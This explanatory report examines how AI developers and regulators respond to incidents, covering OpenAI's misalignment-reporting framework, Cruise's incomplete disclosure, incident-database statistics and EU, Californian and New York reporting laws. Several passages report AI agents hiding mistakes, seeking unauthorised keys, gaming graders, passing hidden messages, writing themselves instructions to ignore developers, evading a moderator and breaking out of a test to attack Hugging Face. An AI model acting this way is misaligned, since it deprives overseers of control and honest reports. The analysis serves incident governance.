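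Party politics could make the next warning less effective. Ortutay and Sanders describe concern about the speed of development as bipartisan, but the fear of extinction is becoming more partisan. The share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61% now, while the share of conservatives has gone from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Much of this change may predate the breaches. If it continues, another breach might mostly alarm people who were already worried.

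## How developers and deployers respond to incidents

The effect of a warning depends first on the company whose system failed, since usually nobody else can change the system or switch it off. Air Canada's website chatbot once wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying. The airline said it would update the chatbot but refused him the refund, and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, as Popchanovska and colleagues recount.

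### The steps of a response

A complete response includes detecting the failure, containing the harm, investigating the cause, repairing the system, compensating the people harmed and disclosing what happened. Air Canada volunteered to repair its system but paid compensation only when ordered to. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* divides the company's response to critical safety incidents into detection and triage, then investigation, mitigation and response, and finally external reporting, with no separate heading for compensation.

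Software can sometimes detect and contain a failure immediately. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a tool that reviews what an agent does in consequential situations, such as when it makes destructive changes, and can stop the conversation. The agent doesn't wait for the review, so a nine-second deletion like the one at PocketOS might finish before the tool reacts. OpenAI warns that the tool can miss problems and advises developers to keep requiring human approval for important actions.

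In spring 2023, after a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment details, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI switched ChatGPT off in Italy, fixed several of the violations the authority had identified, and restored the service within weeks.

Repairs can be hard to judge from outside. ChatGPT falsely stated that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons. OpenAI later changed the model so that it searches current news articles when looking for information. This makes the false story less likely to appear, but its cause may still be in the model.

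### Responses in 9,705 incident entries

Popchanovska and colleagues tried to find out which responses are common. They took 9,705 entries from AIM (7,027), AIAAIC (1,478) and the AIID (1,200), with one news article for each. A language model, GPT-5-mini, read each article and listed the actions that anyone had reportedly taken in response to the incident. It found none in 2,803 entries (29%), though some of those articles didn't describe an AI incident. For nearly all the others, the model then chose up to five labels from a list of 32 types of response.

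Of the 32 types, 23 came from an MIT scheme based on 831 measures that published frameworks recommend. The researchers added nine after reading about responses that the scheme didn't list separately, including lawsuits, compensation and denial. The 32 types form eight categories. This table combines four of the categories into two rows, whose shares are calculated from the other published totals.

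| Category | Examples | Share of labels, AIAAIC | Share of labels, AIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational processes | Investigating the incident, restoring a service | 33.1% | 30.4% |
| Transparency and accountability | Reporting the incident, opening an appeals channel | 26.6% | 26.1% |
| Legal and regulatory action | A lawsuit, a regulator's order | 11.6% | 15.2% |
| Governance; technical and security measures | An ethics board, a content filter | About 15% | About 15% |
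| Restrictions; financial and market measures | Disabling a feature, paying compensation | About 13% | About 12% |
| Avoidance and denial | Rejecting responsibility | 1.2% | 1.3% |

The AIID's figures are similar, with 34.6% for operational processes, 29.7% for transparency and 0.9% for denial. When entries are counted instead of labels, legal or regulatory action appears in 33.5% to 44.6% of classified entries, depending on the database. Restrictions appear in 19.5% to 25.2%, and financial or market measures in 12.6% to 15.8%.

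The most common type of response is an investigation of the incident. This may be partly because the researchers used only the first article linked to each entry. An early article can mention that a company has opened an investigation, but not what it found or whether the victim received any money a year later.

The model found some response in 95% of the AIID entries, while Richards and colleagues found one in only 5.8% of new AIID incidents, because the two teams counted different things. Richards and colleagues count only responses from the organisation allegedly responsible, whereas Popchanovska and colleagues also count actions by courts, regulators and others, as well as promises not yet kept. In one entry, the model even extracted a security company's statistics on blocked phishing attempts and general advice to check web addresses as responses.

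The labels seem reliable enough for rough totals. Two people independently labelled 300 of the entries and chose the same set of labels for only 81, but their agreement after correcting for chance was fairly high (a kappa of 0.76). The model's labels matched each person's more closely than the two people's labels matched each other. However, both people and the model were given only the names of the types, without definitions, so all three may have misinterpreted some types in the same way.

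Denial is probably much more common than the table shows, because journalists rarely have anything to report when a company says nothing. The researchers also think the category is undercounted.

### Who accepts responsibility

Richards and colleagues examined the 163 reports that the AIID's editors had by then tagged as responses. Only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had made on its own initiative. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its release. Another was a report by the operator of a security robot that had run into a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. In the statements, the companies expressed a wish to learn but didn't explain what they had learned or would do differently.

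In many of the other reports, the developer or deployer commented at the request of journalists or regulators, and often blamed someone else. When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of publishing AI-written articles under invented authors' names, its publisher said an outside supplier had assured it that humans wrote them. When a tool for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than advertised, its developer pointed out that customers could adjust it. Either reply may be true, but if the developer and deployer blame each other, the patient has nobody to complain to.

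Companies that both build and run a system account for 45% of all the incidents but only 33% of those with a tagged response, even though they can't shift the blame as easily. When these companies did respond to harm to their users, legislators or existing laws had forced them to in several cases. Detroit's police also tightened their rules on facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

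### OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment

On 5 September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that it had not told the public about its agents' posts on the German wiki, and promised rules for such cases, as SiliconANGLE reported. The researchers who exposed the episode had rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports.

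The framework covers cases such as new ways for models to act without authorisation, coordinate with other models or evade oversight, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). Any employee can flag a suspected case. OpenAI's safety and alignment teams then review it and put it on one of three tracks, which Fried and Sabin describe:

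- **Ready for disclosure**: OpenAI aims to publish a report within six business days.
- **Minor investigation**: it aims to publish within 12 business days.
- **Larger investigation**: this takes longer, and is mostly for complex cases that involve third parties.

If reviewers decide against disclosure, an employee who disagrees can take the case to senior leadership. OpenAI says it favours openness when it is unsure how much a case matters. It may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating, but legal or security obligations can delay the details.

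The first six reports concern models that hid mistakes, looked for passwords or keys they had no permission to use, put files on the public internet, or passed messages between training runs that should have been separate. Each report describes what a model did, its task, and sometimes how often the behavior occurred. For example, an unreleased model in the Astra family wrote itself instructions to ignore its developers' messages, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. In an October 2025 case, staff were testing whether a model could cite public sources. The model couldn't find what it needed, so it uploaded a file to a public host and tried to cite that. OpenAI thinks the model was probably trying to satisfy the grading system, according to ИноСМИ's *На Западе опомнились* (2026), a Russian translation of a WIRED article.

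OpenAI says it observed the six behaviours over the previous six months, so it may have noticed the October upload long after it happened. A deadline for publishing doesn't make anyone notice an incident sooner.

It could still have made a difference this summer. One of the six cases, from May, concerns agents that used an internal software store as a message board, apparently the one an OpenAI team noticed late that month. If someone had flagged it on Friday 29 May and reviewers had chosen the 12-day track, the report would have been due on 16 June, about three weeks before agents set up the new board they used in the attack on Hugging Face.

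OpenAI alone chooses what to report, which is an obvious weakness. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that the process "remains internal and voluntary", although he called it a step in the right direction. Senior leaders, who have the most to lose from bad publicity, also hear the appeals.

OpenAI replies that no industry-wide standard exists, so it has started with a voluntary one. Kai Chen, who leads research on its alignment team, hopes it will inform shared standards and regulations, and the company wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators. This answer is reasonable for the first months, but it doesn't yet meet OpenAI's own demand that decisions about AI rest on evidence outsiders can examine, because outsiders can't examine cases they don't know about.

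The emphasis on *new* behaviour may also be a problem. OpenAI kept quiet about the wiki because it considered the case similar to misalignment it had already made public, and reviewers could use the same reasoning to withhold any repeat. But people need to hear about repeats to know whether a repair worked.

### Withdrawing a model, a training run or a fleet

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model for long-running tasks misbehaved during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored access.

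OpenAI also checked the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than had been caught before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. In one of these, the model searched other running machines without a good reason after a resource disappeared, and it also tried, unsuccessfully, to search some that belonged to other employees. Someone less familiar with the model might have rated that action as more severe.

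This is better evidence than most companies provide, because it compares the same situations with and without the repair. But a replay of known failures can't show how the safeguards would handle new ones. The safeguards were also for everyday internal use, whereas the breach of Hugging Face that month began in a security test. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises the company for taking the model offline and for a candid report. He adds that OpenAI didn't share the report on its official account because it feared people would take it for hype.

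After the breach, OpenAI went further and paused training of its next model, Astra, for two weeks. A larger training run remained on hold while the company worked on new safeguards. In an interview that thezvi quotes, Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". The value of the pause depends on what OpenAI changed during those two weeks. OpenAI says the released version of Astra did not write itself instructions to ignore its developers, which is encouraging.

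Anthropic has concentrated on explaining individual cases. It withdrew its first, more favorable account of its models' intrusions after its own experiments pointed to recklessness. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), it called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", which few companies would write about their own product. Its assessments are more useful to other developers than a brief notice would be, but Anthropic, like OpenAI, is investigating itself.

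Robotaxi companies can withdraw a system from the places where it fails. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide, Fortune reported. Its cars still gave more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026) reports that the company had also issued two safety recalls by the end of the month, one of which had no fix yet.

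The freeway pause was effective containment because it kept the cars from driving into closed freeways. It was Waymo's second freeway pause in 2026. The two may have had different causes, but resuming service after the first evidently didn't ensure that the cars were ready for every freeway. When a company issues a recall without a fix, owners and regulators learn about the defect, but the repair comes later.

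### What Cruise left out in 2023

The best-known example of an incomplete disclosure came from Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

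Cruise staff met officials the next day and planned to show them a video of the crash instead of describing it. Poor internet connections interrupted the video in some of the meetings. The staff knew the car had dragged a pedestrian but didn't mention it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, later blamed poor leadership and hostility toward regulators more than a plan to deceive them.

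California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented their safety. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere. It recalled 950 cars to change how the software behaved after a collision, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 it admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

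The software fix was fairly simple, and Cruise could have offered it in the first week. By leaving the dragging out of its account, Cruise made officials doubt everything else it told them about its cars. Cost and other factors also contributed to the end of the business, so honesty might not have saved it.

### Whether a response prevents the next incident

A response can make a repeat less likely only if it changes the system, its permissions, or how people use it. Narrower access and Waymo's pause should help, at least while they last, but an apology alone shouldn't. Popchanovska and colleagues draw on crisis communication research that sorts public responses into denying the problem, making excuses for it, and rebuilding trust through apology or compensation. Compensation can help a victim as well as protect a reputation. Denial does the most damage because it delays information that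 would lead someone to stop the harm.

Punishing one offender doesn't reliably stop others from making the same mistake. A New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented, and the story became famous. A lawyer in Utah was later sanctioned for the same thing. In California, a judge questioned the citations in a brief, and the lawyers' revised version still contained false ones. Their two firms had to pay $31,000. Perhaps even more lawyers would have done this without the fines, but nobody has measured the effect.

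Voluntary restrictions can also be short-lived. The technology site CNET had to correct more than half of its AI-written stories. It told staff in January 2023 that it would stop using AI to write articles, and by February it was reportedly preparing to start again.

Popchanovska and colleagues recorded which responses people reported, but not whether those responses worked. To find out, researchers would need to compare the failure rate, not just the number of failures, before and after the response.

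If the incident rate falls after a repair, the repair might not be the cause. Companies usually act after an unusually bad period, and the next period would probably have been better anyway. A fair test would compare the repaired system with a similar unrepaired one, or restore the repaired system for only some users at first.

Companies hold most of the necessary data but seldom publish it. For Waymo, the useful figure would be how often its cars wrongly enter a freeway closure when they encounter one, both before the pause and after the cars return.

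## What regulators require after an incident

Companies hold most of the data about AI failures, and lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have begun to make them report some of it. The new rules cover only very serious incidents, so most cases in the public databases would not qualify. It is doubtful that even the agent breaches of 2026 would.

### The three laws

The EU's AI Act requires reports of a *serious incident*. Sidhu and colleagues quote the definition, which covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

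- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

California's SB 53 applies to *frontier developers*, companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must report a *critical safety incident*, which means one of four events:

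1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the settings that training produces), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it doesn't count.

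A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

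The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same four events. New York had earlier planned to tie reporting to 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, most capable general-purpose models | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | In practice from December 2027 | Since August 2025 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
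| Trigger | Serious incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Who reports | The system's developer | The model's developer | The frontier developer | The frontier developer |
| To whom | The authority in the country where it happened, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
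| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | "Without undue delay" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Must harm have occurred? | Yes, though an infringement of rights is enough | The same | Yes, except when a model deceives its developer | The same as California |

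Suppose a frontier model that runs a high-risk system in Europe escapes its developer's control and causes a death, and the developer learns of this at noon on 1 March 2028. The developer would have to report to New York by noon on 4 March, to the European authority by 11 March and to California by 16 March. If more people were in immediate danger, the developer would also have to warn the police or another suitable American authority by noon on 2 March.

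After reporting an incident in the EU, the developer must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It must also tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This is sensible because a quick repair can destroy evidence. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's staff rebuilt a faulty service and happened to wipe the message board its agents had been using.

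### The delay to the EU's high-risk rules

Under the AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is used for certain purposes, such as identifying people by their faces or ranking job applicants, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for these systems. Its preamble explains that compliance was more burdensome than expected because the technical standards were late and many national authorities and assessment procedures were not ready.

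White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the postponement came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk rules would have started to apply. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems with the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

The article on incident reporting still has its original start date of 2 August 2026. But it binds only the developers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define which systems are high-risk don't apply yet, so it seems that nobody has to report under this article before December 2027. This is an inference from the text, though *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) also concludes that the high-risk rules don't apply yet.

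Suppose German police arrested the wrong man in 2028 after a false match like the one in Alvi Choudhury's case. Police face matching is on the Act's high-risk list, and a wrongful arrest might well infringe his fundamental rights. The software's developer would then have 15 days to report it. But if the software was on the market before December 2027 and had not changed significantly since, the developer and the police would have until August 2030 to comply with the Act. Neither American law would cover the arrest, because face-matching software is not a frontier model.

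### What applies to general-purpose models now

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Act doesn't specify how many days they have to report, but a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets deadlines of two to 15 days, and OpenAI has signed it, as Hennis notes.

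Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The reporting duty still depends on what "serious" means. DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has broadly criticised the Act for leaving many of the definition's terms vague or undefined. The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on high-risk systems by 2 August 2025 but only opened a consultation on a draft on 26 September. Under the draft, an "incident or malfunction" can include misclassifications, downtime or unexpected behaviour, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation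 on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. That makes the first half of the definition easy to meet, but the incident must also lead to one of the four harms.

### The 2026 breaches under each law

No regulator has published a ruling on the attack on Hugging Face or the takeover of the German wiki, so the classifications here are inferences from the laws' wording.

The strongest case for calling the Hugging Face breach a serious incident under the EU's definition is harm to property. Nobody died, and any disruption was reversible because the company could rebuild its machines. The stolen internal datasets might raise a question of fundamental rights if they contained personal data. Hugging Face plainly had costs, but it is unclear whether they amount to "serious" harm. Hennis thinks the breach fits the Act's framework, but that conclusion seems premature.

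Even if the harm was serious, OpenAI may not have had to report it. An agent in a security test is not obviously a high-risk system, so the reporting duty for general-purpose models is more likely to apply. But only OpenAI was using the model mainly responsible for the incident, and the law may not cover a model that is unavailable outside the company.

In California, only the fourth event could apply, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The agents got around limits on internet access and on contact with one another. Hiding messages from OpenAI would be deception, but using a route that someone left open might not be. The exemption for evaluations probably wouldn't help OpenAI, because it designed the test to provoke hacking, not deception of its own staff. The breach would also have to demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. A cautious company would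 report an attack by 700 agents that no human was directing, though a company could also defend a decision not to report it.

The wiki incident is easier to assess. Of the four harms, Hennis finds only property damage arguable, since posts on a dormant website fall far short of serious damage. The case under Californian law is also weak. The agents made backup copies to get around a moderator, but the moderator was not their developer. They also shared tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests, which is closer to subverting its controls, but it would be hard to show that this made a catastrophe materially more likely.

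New York's law was not yet in effect at the time; it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Applying it to a similar case next year would lead to the same conclusions, but with a shorter reporting deadline.

Gomez and colleagues criticise both the EU's and California's definitions of a grave incident. A developer can't easily check in a few days whether it has infringed any EU obligation on fundamental rights. California's numerical thresholds are much clearer, but they are so high that they exclude a wide range of harm. A breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below both the 50-injury and $1 billion thresholds.

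They prefer something like the EU's rules for computer failures in finance, which have several moderate thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or €100,000 in losses. Those rules also make companies combine failures with the same root cause, which neither SB 53 nor the AI Act does. These thresholds would not transfer directly to AI, because a bank knows how many of its clients can't reach their accounts, while a chatbot's developer may not know how many users took bad advice.

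### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

By mid-October 2026, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report from the same day that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Commission had not announced the investigations.

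Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers the companies' tests. The exemption makes sense for a test that stays in the laboratory but is harder to justify once the test reaches someone else's servers. A court might still apply it to those tests, which would leave the EU with detailed rules for models on the market and almost none for testing, the stage at which the best-known breaches of 2026 happened.

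### When to refer an incident to other countries

None of these laws settles when one government should involve others. Gomez and colleagues propose a test with eight criteria, which an official would apply in order:

1. **Cause:** AI was a causal factor.
2. **Scope:** no existing legal exemption, such as the one for military systems, excludes the incident.
3. **Immediate referral:** a model helped with a weapon of mass destruction, somebody took a model's weights, or the developer lost control.
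4. **Pattern:** if the incident shares a root cause with other recent ones, the official assesses them together.
5. **Harm:** the harm falls into a recognised category and reaches level 4 or 5 on MIT's scale.
6. **Spread:** containing the incident requires international coordination.
7. **Irreversibility:** permanent damage in one country has effects in others.
8. **Near miss:** a narrowly averted incident revealed a weakness that other systems or countries share.

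The result is a referral, an alert to other countries, or no international action. A case that meets the third criterion goes straight to referral, even if nobody has yet come to harm. This idea comes from the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. A developer who sees a model help with a weapon usually can't see what the user does next, so waiting for proof of harm could mean acting too late to stop it.

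They tried the test on ten cases, most of them real incidents:

| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| Referral | Chinese state-linked hackers' use of Claude; sexualised images from Grok; psychological harm among chatbot users; Russian military intelligence's fake-news campaigns; a Russian network that planted disinformation in AI training data |
| Alert | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer |
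| No action | An alleged ricin plot in India; Israeli military targeting; a school shooter whose conversations OpenAI had flagged but allegedly not reported |

The test worked best on sudden, severe incidents in which AI's role was clear, such as the hacking campaign. It also worked well on Moltbook. Security researchers got into its database in under three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm rated only level 2 or 3, but an attacker could have raised it to level 4 or 5, so the near-miss criterion triggered an alert.

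Two of the five referrals are questionable. The Grok images and the psychological harm had to reach level 4 to qualify, but both fit the scale's description of level 3. On a strict reading, both would probably have led to alerts instead, leaving three referrals. The two Russian cases also overlap, since both include the same network of websites.

A more basic limitation is that nobody independently established which incidents deserved a referral. The people who designed the test also chose the cases and judged the results, and they acknowledge that others might judge differently. The exercise is good evidence of where the criteria are hard to apply, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate.

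Of the 2026 breaches, the Hugging Face attack would probably meet the test for immediate referral, because OpenAI had lost control of its agents. That seems right, but none of the three laws clearly requires it. If the agents in the wiki incident had permission to use the web, that incident would lead to an alert at most. But "loss of control" needs a careful definition. If it included every escape from a test environment, governments could exchange urgent referrals about thousands of harmless escapes.

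Better criteria wouldn't help with incidents that no developer can detect. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, Gomez and Machado point out that some state influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies and journalists found them.

### What the Paris Call adds

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

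Shared alerts would still be an improvement. A report under SB 53 goes to California's emergency office, which may pass it on to the federal government and other state agencies but has no duty to warn other companies. If OpenAI had told other developers in May that its agents were building message boards, they could have searched their own records for the same behaviour. The promise will achieve this only if the signatories consider such behaviour worth an alert, and a company that stays silent faces no penalty.

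### Compulsory, voluntary and confidential reports

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws on case studies of nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, treats compulsion and anonymity as separate choices. It considers roles for both compulsory reports above a threshold and voluntary channels. Existing arrangements that bear on AI show how the choices combine:

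| | Public | Confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | Companies' reports to investors | Reports under SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
| Voluntary | OpenAI's misalignment reports | NASA's aviation reporting system, as a model |

Requiring companies to report doesn't by itself produce much information. Listed companies must file reports for investors, but they hardly ever describe specific AI incidents in them. Voluntary reports depend on the company's goodwill, as OpenAI's silence about the wiki showed.

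It also matters which agency receives the reports. The nine case studies include both regulators and agencies without regulatory powers. NASA doesn't license pilots, so they can report mistakes to it without telling their regulator. In New York, a large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Such penalties suit a duty to report deaths, but they would probably produce fewer frank accounts of embarrassing mistakes than NASA receives.

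Both American laws exempt incident reports from public records requests, and outsiders will get only anonymised totals once a year. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's is due a year later.

A total of zero would be easy to misread, because three of the four events require death, injury or the materialisation of a catastrophic risk. Zero is therefore the most likely total even in a year with many alarming failures, and the public would learn very little from it about how close any of those failures came to a disaster.

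### The dispute over near misses

According to Gomez and colleagues, no binding AI law has a general requirement for companies to report near misses. California moved away from requiring such reports while drafting SB 53. Amendments listed in a California State Assembly document limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

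The case for including near misses is that people can learn from them before anyone dies. International aviation rules require near misses to be investigated without assigning blame, and banking rules treat them as information about risk. The case is arguably stronger in AI, because often only the developer can see a failure at this stage, and it has the least incentive to mention it. For instance, two victims of the Claude intrusions had not noticed them.

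The number of reports is not a decisive objection to reporting, because a large agency could afford the staff to read them. If companies sent a regulator 20,000 episodes a year and each took an hour to read, the work would occupy about 12 people, each working 1,700 hours a year. Sidhu and colleagues do warn that large numbers of automatic alerts already create a lot of work for the people who check them. Recognising the few reports that matter is harder than reading them all, and OpenAI's leaders failed to recognise the importance of the agents' message board.

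Companies also worry about liability. According to act legal, the Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the reported facts can still hurt the company in court. A company that has described a dangerous tendency in its model will find it hard to claim in a later lawsuit that the harm was unforeseeable. Lawmakers could bar the use of near-miss reports as evidence in court. Companies would then be more willing to write them, but victims might find it harder to prove their cases.

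The most serious objection to a reporting duty is that it can encourage companies not to look for incidents. In California the 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that never searches its records may have nothing to report. Under a rule that penalized every near miss, Anthropic, which searched its records, would have faced more trouble than a competitor that never looked. New York's reporting period also begins when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. This makes it harder to delay a conclusion, but it doesn't stop a company from avoiding the facts in the first place.

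These objections are good reasons not to require an urgent report of every near miss, but they don't justify ignoring near misses altogether. A short list of events that companies must always report would avoid most of the overload. An obvious candidate is an AI agent getting from a test into an outsider's systems, whether or not it does any damage. For other near misses, regular totals would be enough if companies also stated how many tests they ran and under what conditions. California already requires large frontier developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and New York will do the same once its law takes effect. Companies could conveniently include the near-miss figures in these summaries.
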